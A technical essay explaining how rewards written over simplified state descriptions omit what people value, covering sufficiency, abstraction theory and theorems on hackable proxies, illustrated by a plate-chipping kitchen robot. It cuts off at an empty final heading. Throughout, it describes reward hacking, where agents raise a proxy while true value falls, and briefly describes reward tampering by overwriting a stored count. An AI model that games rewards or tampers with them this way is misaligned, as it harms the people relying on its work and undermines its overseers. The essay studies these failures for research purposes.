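# When the state abstraction a reward is written over leaves out what matters

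## Rewards written over a simplified description of the world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. People have to supply the reward, and they usually write it over a short description of the world, such as a list of the objects in view, a handful of true-or-false facts or a score from an image model. Researchers call such a description a state abstraction. It makes rewards easier to write and agents easier to train, but two situations with the same description earn the same reward, even if people would much prefer one to the other. Training then gives the agent no reason to bring about the better one, and a test that uses the same description will not show the difference.

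### States, actions, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in six parts:

- a set S of states, each a complete configuration of the world
- a set A of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each step
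- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1
- a probability for each starting state

"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing.

An agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds about 0.36 to the return. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

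Abel assumes, following Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward, while noting that the assumption deserves more philosophical scrutiny. Whether or not it is true, relying on it means that the reward function must state the whole goal. Agents do not perceive reward by themselves. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that someone must program it, even when the agent works in the physical world.

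### State abstractions and their cells

A state abstraction is a function φ: S → X that maps each full state s to a simpler description φ(s). Abel's example is an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The full state gives the agent's position across the hall and along it. The position across the hall doesn't affect reaching the exit, so the abstraction can drop it. This reduces a hallway 10 squares wide and 100 long from 1,000 states to 100.

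All the full states that φ maps to the same description x form a cell, written φ⁻¹(x). In the hallway, each cell is one row of squares. Every state belongs to exactly one cell, so choosing φ means choosing which differences between states to ignore.

A reward over the abstraction has the form r(φ(s)), or r(φ(s), a) if it also depends on the action. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, builds rewards this way, first computing a reward for each abstract state and then giving that same reward to every full state in its cell.

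Abel's theory starts with a reward defined on full states. An abstraction is good if some policy restricted to it still earns nearly as much of that reward as the best unrestricted policy. The hallway abstraction passes this test because the goal was to reach the exit. If the goal had been to keep to the right-hand wall, the same abstraction would have been useless. A designer who picks the abstraction first and then writes the reward over it cannot run this test, because there is no earlier reward to compare with.

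### Four common kinds

The simplest abstraction is a short set of hand-chosen variables. In Devidze's test environment LineK, an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It must pick up a key somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal between 0.9 and 1. The abstraction keeps two variables, which of twenty equal segments the agent is in and whether it has the key, giving 40 cells. It discards the agent's exact position within the segment.

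A list of objects is a richer description. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of Atari video games that supply such a list at every step, giving each object's category, position, width, height and colour. The list for Ms. Pac-Man includes the ghosts but not the maze, because OCAtari treats static things as background. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause trouble for agents learning that game, and they provide the picture alongside the list.

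Other designers work with propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. A labelling function determines which ones hold. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), it maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, written L: S → 2^P, where P is the set of propositions and 2^P the set of all its subsets. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) label each step instead, and give the example of a small office of 12 by 9 squares. Its eight propositions stand for the coffee machine, the mail, the office, the decorations and four marked spots. Ordinary floor squares get the empty set. An agent that steps onto the coffee machine, steps back and walks down two squares to the office produces the sequence "nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office" and earns a reward of 1. The reward here depends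 on the whole sequence of labels, which a small finite-state machine called a reward machine tracks.

Finally, the description may be the output of a neural network, such as a caption, a detector's confidence or a similarity score. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such schemes. One family uses models in the style of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and takes the match between the camera image and the written goal as the reward. A system called TOPReward asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true". The description is then a single number. Each cell contains every scene that gets the same number, and nobody chose these cells or could list them.

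In practice, the kinds are mixed. For example, an object list often comes from a learned detector. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that a reward written as code needs a symbolic version of the environment to refer to. In the system it describes, an expert supplies this version as a hierarchy of Python classes, and a language model writes the reward from a plain instruction.

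### A kitchen robot

Suppose a robot clears a table and loads a dish rack. The full state s includes the shape and surface of every plate, the water on the counter and the people in the room. A camera feeds an object detector, a network that finds things in images, and the detector returns a list φ(s) with one entry per dish. Each entry holds a class, such as "plate", and a position. At the end of each episode, the reward r(φ(s)) is the number of entries whose position lies inside the rack, so a robot that racks nine dishes earns 9.

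The list has no entry for chips. Nine intact plates in the rack and nine chipped plates in the same places produce the same list, so the two states fall into the same cell and both earn 9. A better camera would not help, because the detector's output would omit the chips even if it had the class and position of every dish right.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses a well-known similar example, a robot that cleans an office and earns reward according to the messes it sees. The paper observes that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about everything else. The kitchen reward likewise gives no weight to chipped plates, regardless of whether its designers care about them.

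### Reward, policy and evaluation can use different descriptions

A robot's "representation" of the kitchen can mean any of three things, which are better distinguished. The reward abstraction is the description over which the designers write the reward. The policy abstraction is the description the policy takes as input. The evaluation abstraction is what the evaluators look at when they judge the robot's work. The same φ may serve as all three, but it does not have to.

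The kitchen robot's policy might take in force readings from the gripper and the raw camera image, in which chips are plainly visible. Its evaluators might read a daily count of racked dishes that comes from the detector's list, or take the plates out and look at them. So the policy's input can include a chip that the reward doesn't count.

In Devidze's LineK experiments, all three descriptions differed. The designed rewards used the 40 cells. One agent used a finer grid of 200 states, another used a grid twice as fine as that, and a third fed its exact location into a neural network. Devidze judged all of them by the original reward, which pays 10 for moving right in the goal area with the key and nothing otherwise. The agents learned with the designed rewards (the neural network slightly less well than the others) and failed to learn with the original one. This is good evidence that a reward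 written over a coarse description can train an agent that uses a finer one. But the setup was favorable, because the segment boundaries fall exactly at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so no cell mixes places that have the key with places that lack it. Devidze also had the original reward available throughout, both to derive the new rewards and to check the agents.

OCAtari uses the opposite arrangement. Its agents received only the horizontal and vertical positions of moving objects in the last two frames, while the reward came from the game itself. On eight games, they did at least as well as agents that learned from pixels.

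The two sorts of coarseness cause different problems. If the kitchen policy takes only the detector's list as input, the robot cannot treat chipped plates separately, no matter how much reward that would bring. If the reward uses only the list, even a robot that detects every chip earns no extra reward for treating chipped plates separately.

### Why designers abstract anyway

For most real tasks, nobody can write a reward over the full state. A standard Atari input image, at 84 by 84 pixels, contains 7,056 numbers, and no one could write by hand the rule that picks out "dish in rack" from the pixels of a kitchen scene. Amodei and colleagues mention that some reward over the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. So a designer who writes a reward by hand mostly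 chooses which abstraction to use rather than whether to use one, and several of the benefits of abstraction are considerable.

A reward written over a good abstraction is readable. A cook with no programming training can understand "one point for every dish in the rack" and object to it. In LineK, 40 cells and three actions give 120 numbers, few enough to print on a page and inspect. Devidze values this because it lets people debug a reward before it misleads an agent. Zhang and colleagues also call rewards in program form flexible and interpretable, but say their reliability depends on whether the available variables capture the intended task. This condition matters because people can easily check the variables in a rule but need outside knowledge to notice that one is missing.

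Learning can also be much faster. Under LineK's original reward, the agent received nothing unless it found the key by chance, picked it up and travelled most of the line within 50 steps. One of the designed rewards gave it a large reward just for picking up the key. The denser reward produced the speed-up, and the abstraction made that reward feasible to compute, since Devidze's method needs too much computation to run directly on a very large state space. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead show the agent the structure of the reward, so that it can exploit the fact that delivering coffee has two stages. They report more efficient learning in both discrete and continuous environments.

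Abstract rewards also carry over from one task to another. The kitchen rule uses classes and positions rather than pixels, so it should work in a kitchen with different tiles and lighting as long as the detector does. The eight office propositions that define coffee delivery can also define mail delivery or a tour of the marked spots. *Discovering Temporal Structure* cites work in the video game Minecraft where rewards written as code, using symbolic features of the game, worked for a variety of long tasks.

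Then there is proof. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, so a designer can establish exactly which sequences of labels it pays for, such as coffee before office with no broken decorations on the way. Devidze proves something more general about rewards that are constant on cells. Suppose that any two states in the same cell differ by at most ε in the original reward. Suppose also that they lead to other cells with the same probabilities, and that the abstraction otherwise distorts the transitions only a little. Then any policy that is optimal for the designed reward falls short of the best achievable original return by at most

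2ε / (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.95 the multiplier on ε is 800, so a reward difference of 0.001 within a cell could reduce the return by up to 0.8. But calculating ε requires a reward already defined on full states. To use the result for the kitchen robot, the designers would first have to decide how much worse a chipped plate in the rack is than a sound one, and nothing in the detector's list would prompt them to consider this.

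## What it means for a description to leave out what matters

The kitchen robot's list of dishes is defective only because somebody cares whether the dishes are chipped. In a workshop that breaks up old plates for mosaics, the same list might contain everything that matters. A definition of "leaving out what matters" therefore has to refer to someone's values. Such definitions usually assume a true utility U, the value the designers would place on a state if they saw all of it. Training uses a proxy reward in place of U, such as the count of racked dishes. Nobody has written down U for a real kitchen, and it is debatable whether people have one, but assuming that it exists makes an exact definition possible.

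### Sufficiency

An abstraction φ is sufficient for U if U is constant on every cell. In symbols, for all states s₁ and s₂,

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then U(s₁) = U(s₂).

U is constant on each cell exactly when some reward over φ equals U everywhere. If U is constant on each cell, let r(x) be its value on cell x, and then r(φ(s)) = U(s). Conversely, any function of φ(s) takes one value per cell, so if it equals U, then U does too. When the condition fails, at least one cell contains two states that differ in value, which is called aliasing.

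Suppose U is 9 for nine sound plates in the rack and 3 for nine chipped ones. The best single reward for their shared cell is 6, which is off by 3 for both. In general, if ε is the largest difference in U within any cell, every reward over φ is off by at least ε/2 in some state. Lowering this bound requires a description that splits the cell where U differs by ε.

### A weaker condition that is often enough

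Designers can manage with less than sufficiency. They need training on the proxy to produce a policy that does well by U, which is possible even if the proxy and U are not equal. A useful condition is that there is some reward over φ for which every optimal policy is good by U. Requiring only that some good policy be optimal is too weak, because a reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement by making every policy optimal.

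Suppose the robot's arm is slow and chips plates only by dropping them, and dropped plates end up on the floor. A careful policy racks nine plates and a careless one racks six. The careful policy earns more reward, even though the list has no entry for chips and its cells mix intact plates with chipped ones. So the reward ranks the two policies correctly although φ is not sufficient.

With a faster gripper that bangs plates against the rack, a rough policy racks twelve plates but chips five, while a careful one still racks nine. The rough policy earns a reward of 12 against 9, but if a chipped plate is worth nothing, it delivers only seven usable plates to the careful policy's nine. Neither U nor φ has changed. Sufficiency depends only on those two, but the weaker condition also depends on what the agent can do and how the world responds, so designers have to check it again whenever either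 changes. They shouldn't expect it to hold by luck, since *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) shows that leaving out terms or fine distinctions usually does not give a proxy that is safe to optimise.

### Abstractions that preserve good decisions

Most theory of state abstraction concerns whether an agent that sees only φ(s) can still act well. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types by what the states in a cell have in common. Several types use the action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Q* is the action value under an optimal policy. The table follows the summary in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman).

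| Type | What states in one cell share | Is the best policy in the abstract problem optimal in the full one? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards, and chances of moving to each cell, for every action | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | Action values under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | Optimal action values | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
| φ_π* | The best action | Not always |

The last type can fail because states with the same best action may differ in value. For example, two rooms off a corridor might each have a box, one containing 10 and the other 1. The best action in both rooms is to open the box, but an abstraction that merges the rooms gives them a single averaged value, so an agent in the corridor has no reason to choose the better door. Similarly, if nobody can mend a chip, the best action after racking a plate may be the same whether or not the robot chipped it earlier. A description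 can therefore be detailed enough for choosing the next action but too coarse for a reward.

Walsh and colleagues give a grid-world example in which the horizontal position alone determines the best action, but planning over only that variable gives a suboptimal policy. Keeping both coordinates, as φ_a* requires, restores optimal planning. The abstraction φ_Q* also keeps a colour variable.

*Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) splits the φ_model condition into reward-irrelevance and transition-irrelevance. The first requires states in a cell to have equal rewards, and the second requires them to have the same probability of leading to any given cell. Sufficiency is reward-irrelevance with U in place of the given reward. It does not include transition-irrelevance, which matters when an agent must plan with φ but not when φ is only the input to a reward.

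Exact equality is rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow states in a cell to differ slightly. If the optimal action values of states in the same cell differ by at most ε for every action, the policy planned over the abstraction loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy, from any starting state. Devidze's bound has the same formula, but its ε measures differences in immediate rewards.

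The proof first shows that averaging within cells shifts each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). This can undervalue the best action and overvalue a worse one, each by up to that amount, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Making such a choice at every step multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.025. For abstractions based on similar rewards and transitions, the bound also grows with the number of states. In a problem with 1,000 states, the size of Abel's hallway, ε would have to be below about 0.0000013 for the bound to be informative. These bounds describe the worst case, but in simulated tasks Abel and colleagues found useful compression with limited losses.

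### The guarantees need the right reward first

All five types refer to a reward, either directly or through values and policies calculated from it. The kitchen designers have no reward on full states. They could try the test with the reward they wrote over the list, but that reward is constant on cells by construction, so its ε is zero for any φ.

In an extreme case, φ maps every state to the single word "kitchen". All states then have the same reward, and every action leads to the only cell with certainty. The φ_model condition therefore holds exactly, and the theory guarantees no loss, but only as measured by this constant reward.

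Using U instead has the same problem as Devidze's bound, because the designers would already have to know how much chips matter. So the guarantees can justify compressing a problem whose reward is already right, but they cannot show that a description chosen before the reward is adequate.

Researchers have mostly worried about a related problem, the difficulty of finding a good abstraction. Abel and colleagues note that finding exact abstractions often requires solving for optimal behaviour, which defeats their purpose. Jong and Stone ask when an agent should ignore a feature, and note that an earlier criterion requires the true model of the environment. They propose discovering abstractions in easy tasks and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues do this cautiously, keeping a feature if it was relevant in any of the sampled tasks. But each of those tasks comes with a reward,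 and if none of the rewards depends on chips, directly or indirectly, the method can discard chips every time.

*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a reward-free version. It keeps what is needed to predict the next values of the relevant state variables, but someone still has to say which variables are relevant.

Refuting sufficiency is much easier than certifying it. It takes one pair of states in the same cell and a person who prefers one of them, and nobody has to write down U. The hard part is thinking of the pair. Once a cook sees two racks with identical lists, one full of chipped plates, they can refute sufficiency in seconds.

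### Omission, misdetection and other failures

Let φ be the description as the designers specify it, and let φ̂ be the output of the perception module, the component that computes the description from raw input (here, the object detector). An omission occurs when U varies within a cell of φ. A misdetection occurs when φ̂(s) differs from φ(s), for example because the detector reports a bowl as a plate. A perfect detector would remove every misdetection but no omissions.

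Misdetection doesn't always destroy information. A detector that always swaps "plate" and "bowl" still distinguishes them, and designers could repair the reward by swapping the words back. The definition also presupposes that φ̂ has a specified correct output. A similarity score between a camera image and the phrase "a tidy kitchen" has none, so if the score ignores chips, nobody can say whether that is a mistake. One can still ask whether U is constant across scenes with the same score.

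A reward can also fail when the description is adequate. Suppose the list now records every chip correctly. The designers might put the wrong weight on a listed feature, subtracting only 0.01 for a chip that people mind as much as losing the plate. Or they might set no penalty because they believe the gripper is too soft to do damage. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies this second kind of failure, where a reward goes wrong because users hold false beliefs about the agent or cannot work out what it will do.

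Even a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour. If all the chipped plates in training were blue, the robot might learn to avoid blue plates and later leave undamaged blue ones on the table. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere. Reward tampering is a separate problem, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) defines as direct interference with reward mechanisms. It would occur if the robot overwrote the stored count.

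Finally, the agent's own view may be too limited for the task. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues try to distinguish such "blind spots" from errors that an actor makes despite seeing everything it needs. In one experiment, people cooked dishes from memory in a kitchen where the researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable. Participants systematically mixed up the two and also forgot ingredients, which is an ordinary slip.

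In a simulation, a colour-blind agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. From 100 data points, the method assigned 70% probability to the right diagnosis, that the agent saw the object's position but not its colour. It was worse at estimating how often the agent acted at random: its most likely estimate was 40%, but the true figure was 10%. The method assumes an observer who knows the full state, the best policy and which actions were errors. Using it to find blind spots in a reward would again require knowing the right reward.

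### Where existing types of misspecification fit

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguish three types. In misweighting, the proxy covers the same things as the true reward but weights them differently. In ontological misspecification, the two use different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time. In scope misspecification, the proxy measures too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

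A scope error is an omission if the reward is computed only from the restricted measurements, because two states that differ only in the traffic on local streets then have the same description. Misweighting requires no omission. An ontological error may or may not involve one. For example, Pan and colleagues class as ontological a COVID proxy that combines infections with the severity of social distancing and ignores political cost. They suggest that strict rules are politically costly when the public sees few signs of infection. If political cost depended only on the rules and those signs, and infection numbers captured the signs, the description would already determine political cost, and the designers would only have to add a term to the formula. If political cost also depended on an approaching election, they would have to add a variable to the description.

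This distinction works only if φ means everything the reward code could have read, not just the total the code computes. Any reward sorts states into groups of equal reward, and if we treated those groups as cells, almost every mistaken formula would count as an omission.

Four of the nine proxies were misweightings, four were ontological and one was a scope error. In Pan and colleagues' summary, the true reward fell for one of the four misweightings and four of the other five. Elsewhere they report that longer training on an Atari misweighting also lowered the true reward, so the contrast is weaker than it appears from these counts. Nine hand-built cases give only slight evidence that missing or substituted quantities do more damage than wrong weights.

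### Hard cases for the definition

An omitted feature may not matter if the agent can't influence it. Suppose U(s) = r(φ(s)) + g(w), where w is the weather at a street party next door. The abstraction isn't sufficient, because U varies with w inside each cell. But the robot's actions don't affect w, so g(w) adds the same amount to every policy's return and the ranking of policies is unchanged. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, John Wentworth similarly observes that people can value the happiness of strangers without ever estimating it, because to make a decision they need to know only what difference each available choice would make.

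This argument holds only if the feature enters U as a separate term. In Pan and colleagues' insulin simulation, one proxy measures health risk, while a patient short of money might want the lowest expected cost. An emergency visit costs $1,350, as much as about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. The agent can't change the patient's finances, but leaving them out is harmful because they affect which treatment is best.

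A second difficulty arises when an unlisted feature always varies with a listed one. Suppose the list records colour, and all the blue plates and no others are always chipped. Any two possible states with the same list then have the same chips, so the abstraction is sufficient over the states that can occur, which are the only ones that matter. If a physical law links the two features, this will hold under any policy, but if the link comes only from how people handled the plates, a robot could break it by chipping the white ones.

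*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures the correlation between proxy and true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls it reward hacking when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than that policy. Pan and colleagues found that the correlation was lower in trained agents than early in training, though usually still high. So a correlation in old data is weak support for leaving a feature out.

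Other features exist only in the history. By the end of the evening, the rack may look the same whether the robot waited for guests to finish or snatched their plates away. Here U has to be a function of histories, and two histories are aliased if they produce the same sequence of descriptions but differ in value. If the list shows the food on each plate at every step, a reward with memory can penalise snatching, just as a reward machine can track whether an agent got coffee before reaching the office, but a reward computed from only the final list can't. More memory won't help if none of the lists indicate whether a guest had finished.

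### Do people have utilities over full states?

A deeper objection is that U is a fiction. People care about plates and guests but have no opinions about complete physical configurations, most of which they couldn't describe.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal depends on concepts that its model of the world no longer contains. The agent might have learned to maintain a temperature, understood as the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The proposed solution is a map m from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. An algorithm chooses m so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible and both predict similar sensor readings. The agent then values a new state by the expected old utility of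 the states it maps to.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right end kept a utility of 1 and the other squares got 0, which seems correct. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

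The procedure has a further limitation when features are missing, because it preserves the old goal along with its omissions. The translated utility is itself written over an abstraction of the new model. If the kitchen robot learned to see chips and translated its count in this way, a sound plate in the rack and a chipped one would naturally both map to the old entry "plate in rack", so they would still be worth the same.

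Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer within their own models of the world instead of observing directly. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so the inputs to their values are not sense data. They also had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the inputs are not complete physical states either. Some of the inputs may not exist, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the human's model may therefore predict badly, but the human's values may be undefined in a better model.

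In a reply to the post, Abram Demski accepted the problem but opposed imposing a translation from outside. He argued that people regularly discover that something they valued isn't real, and that an AI should learn and follow their views about good ways to adjust. Wentworth agreed that the best solution would need this, but still expected a general method of matching concepts to work in most cases and to report an error in cases like ghosts.

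Vanessa Kosoy thought the question was close to de Blanc's and added that people's models change as they learn. Kosoy's formal sketch starts with a loosely specified model that contains the valued things. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must come with a map into that model, so the reward stays defined whichever hypothesis is true. Richard Ngo expected a highly capable AI to understand what people mean by their words. Wentworth answered that designers would still have to make the training signal refer to that meaning.

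The objection rules out a complete U that already exists and only has to be looked up, but the definition needs much less. Let c(s) be the situation as people would describe it in their own concepts if they knew the relevant facts, and let v(c(s)) be the value they place on it. Sufficiency then requires v(c(s₁)) = v(c(s₂)) whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). The example of chipped plates still works under this version, because cooks have the concept of a chipped plate and know which rack they prefer.

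If people haven't decided how a concept applies to a case, the definition doesn't settle that case until they do. A cook may have no opinion about hairline cracks that only ultrasound can reveal, and may form one after learning that plates with these cracks shatter in the dishwasher. A description can therefore stop being sufficient when people learn something new, even if the kitchen and the detector stay the same.

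## How optimisation turns an omission into a loss

An abstraction that isn't sufficient can still be harmless, as long as the kitchen robot chips few plates. Training can make it harmful by changing how often the robot chips plates, because the reward doesn't reflect that change.

### The best reward over an abstraction depends on the policy

Suppose the designers know U for every state but must give each cell of φ a single number. Let U(s) be the value added at one step, so that values add up as rewards do, and let d_π(s) be the share of its steps that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted. A natural aim is to keep the average squared error small:

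Σₛ d_π(s) [U(s) − r(φ(s))]².

Each cell has its own value of r, so the designers can minimise this one cell at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for cell x,

r_π(x) = Σ d_π(s) U(s) / Σ d_π(s),

where both sums run over the states in x. This is the average of U within the cell, weighted by how often π visits each state.

For π itself, this reward gives exactly the right total, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel within each cell. For another policy π′, it overstates the value per step by

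Σₓ d_π′(x) [r_π(x) − r_π′(x)],

where d_π′(x) is the share of steps that π′ spends in cell x. If π′ meets the same mix of states within each cell as π did, the error is zero, even if it visits some cells far more often. The error comes entirely from changes in the mix. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a similar dependence in what agents learn to represent: an agent can drop a variable that is redundant under its own policy, and then generalise badly to other trajectories in the same environment.

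### The kitchen robot in numbers

Let an intact dish in the rack be worth 1 and a chipped one −2, since someone has to find it and throw it away. The proxy reward is 1 for either. The robot can work carefully or fast.

| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes racked per hour | 10 | 20 |
| Share intact | 95% | 40% |
| Proxy reward per hour | 10 | 20 |
| True value per hour | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 8 − 24 = −16 |
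| Average true value per dish | 0.85 | −0.80 |

Training on the proxy favours fast work. The proxy doubles while the true value drops by 24.5.

Better data would not fix the reward, because no reward per dish makes careful work the best option. A positive reward favours fast work, a negative one favours idleness, and zero makes careful work, fast work and idleness equal. If the designers watched the careful robot and fitted the most accurate reward per dish, they would get 0.85. That is exactly right for careful work, but it values fast work at 17 an hour, which is 33 too high. If they then refitted the reward to the fast robot, they would get −0.80 per dish, and the robot would do best by racking nothing.

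A designer who knew these figures could reward the robot for the first ten dishes each hour and penalise it for any more. This reward uses only the detector's list, and it works as long as speed determines damage. But it would also penalise a robot with a better gripper that could safely rack twenty dishes an hour.

The omission is also harmless if the damage is small enough. If a share q of the dishes is intact, the average dish is worth 3q − 2, so fast work at twenty dishes an hour is better than careful work whenever q is above about 81%. The loss requires a robot that can change the share of chipped plates and gains proxy reward by doing so. The robot doesn't have to "want" to chip plates, because it can give up plate condition for speed without losing reward.

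### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe however the optimisation goes. Write J₁(π) for a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Fast and careful work are a pair of policies that the proxy and true returns rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Simplification is a stricter condition, under which the proxy must turn at least one true difference between policies into a tie but may not reverse any difference or break any tie.

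Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and a reward is a list of three numbers, one per room in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although their true values are 1 and 2. In the last row, the proxy gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but their true values are 2.5 and 3. Roughly, an omission is safe here if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing kept. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable but still not a simplification, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen,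 and the true reward does not.

These results cover only eight policies, in which the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe, because it can rank two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

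Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank any policies differently are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem makes no assumption about how the environment works. It also holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it, so considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't rule out hacking.

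### Why linearity makes the condition so strict

The reason is that return is linear in visit counts. If F^π(s, a) is the discounted number of times π takes action a in state s, then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a).

We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The reward R is then a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies along it. Policies with equal returns lie on the same hyperplane perpendicular to R.

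Unless the true reward and the proxy point in the same direction (ignoring differences that no policy can affect), there is a direction from any point in the space of visit counts that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the available policies fill even a small region around the point, some of them lie in that direction. A linear proxy that gives two policies the same return also does so for any other two whose visit counts differ by the same amounts, so it can't ignore details only where they don't matter, as a nonlinear proxy might.

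Every reward over the detector's list gives the same value to racking ten chipped plates as to racking ten intact ones, so none ranks all policies as U does. By the theorem, every such reward that ranks any policy above another is hackable, and adjusting its numbers can't fix this.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general argument. If some small change to a policy raises one value function and lowers another, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The argument applies to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world as well as agents with an inaccurate reward.

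Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even with this correction, the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the designers' own proxy may not be one.

### A proxy that covers only some of what matters

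A hackable pair may be one that training never reaches, and the loss may be slight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model in which the agent does get there and the loss can be as large as you like. They assume the following:

- A state is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Attribute i can't fall below a floor bᵢ.
- U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
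- A state is feasible only if its cost C(s) is at most 0. The cost is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for resources.
- The proxy is a fixed, continuous function of fewer than L attributes, and rises with each of them.
- The robot changes the world continuously, passing only through feasible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Here φ keeps the attributes in the proxy and discards the others.

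Their first theorem is that if the robot's path converges to a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the path would not yet have converged.

That need not be bad, since the gains might outweigh the sacrifice, but the second theorem gives a condition under which they don't. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worth less than u. This condition holds exactly when, for any such proxy and any u, a low enough floor on a missing attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with a true utility of u or less.

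The main direction of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Lowering an attribute missing from the proxy frees resources to raise one the proxy includes. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u. The robot eventually exceeds the old maximum, so it must reach a state worth less than u.

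Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality raises true utility at first, but true utility then levels off and falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Maximising the proxy, taken as the sum of revenue and engagement quality, gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true utility of 14.1.

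### Objections to this model

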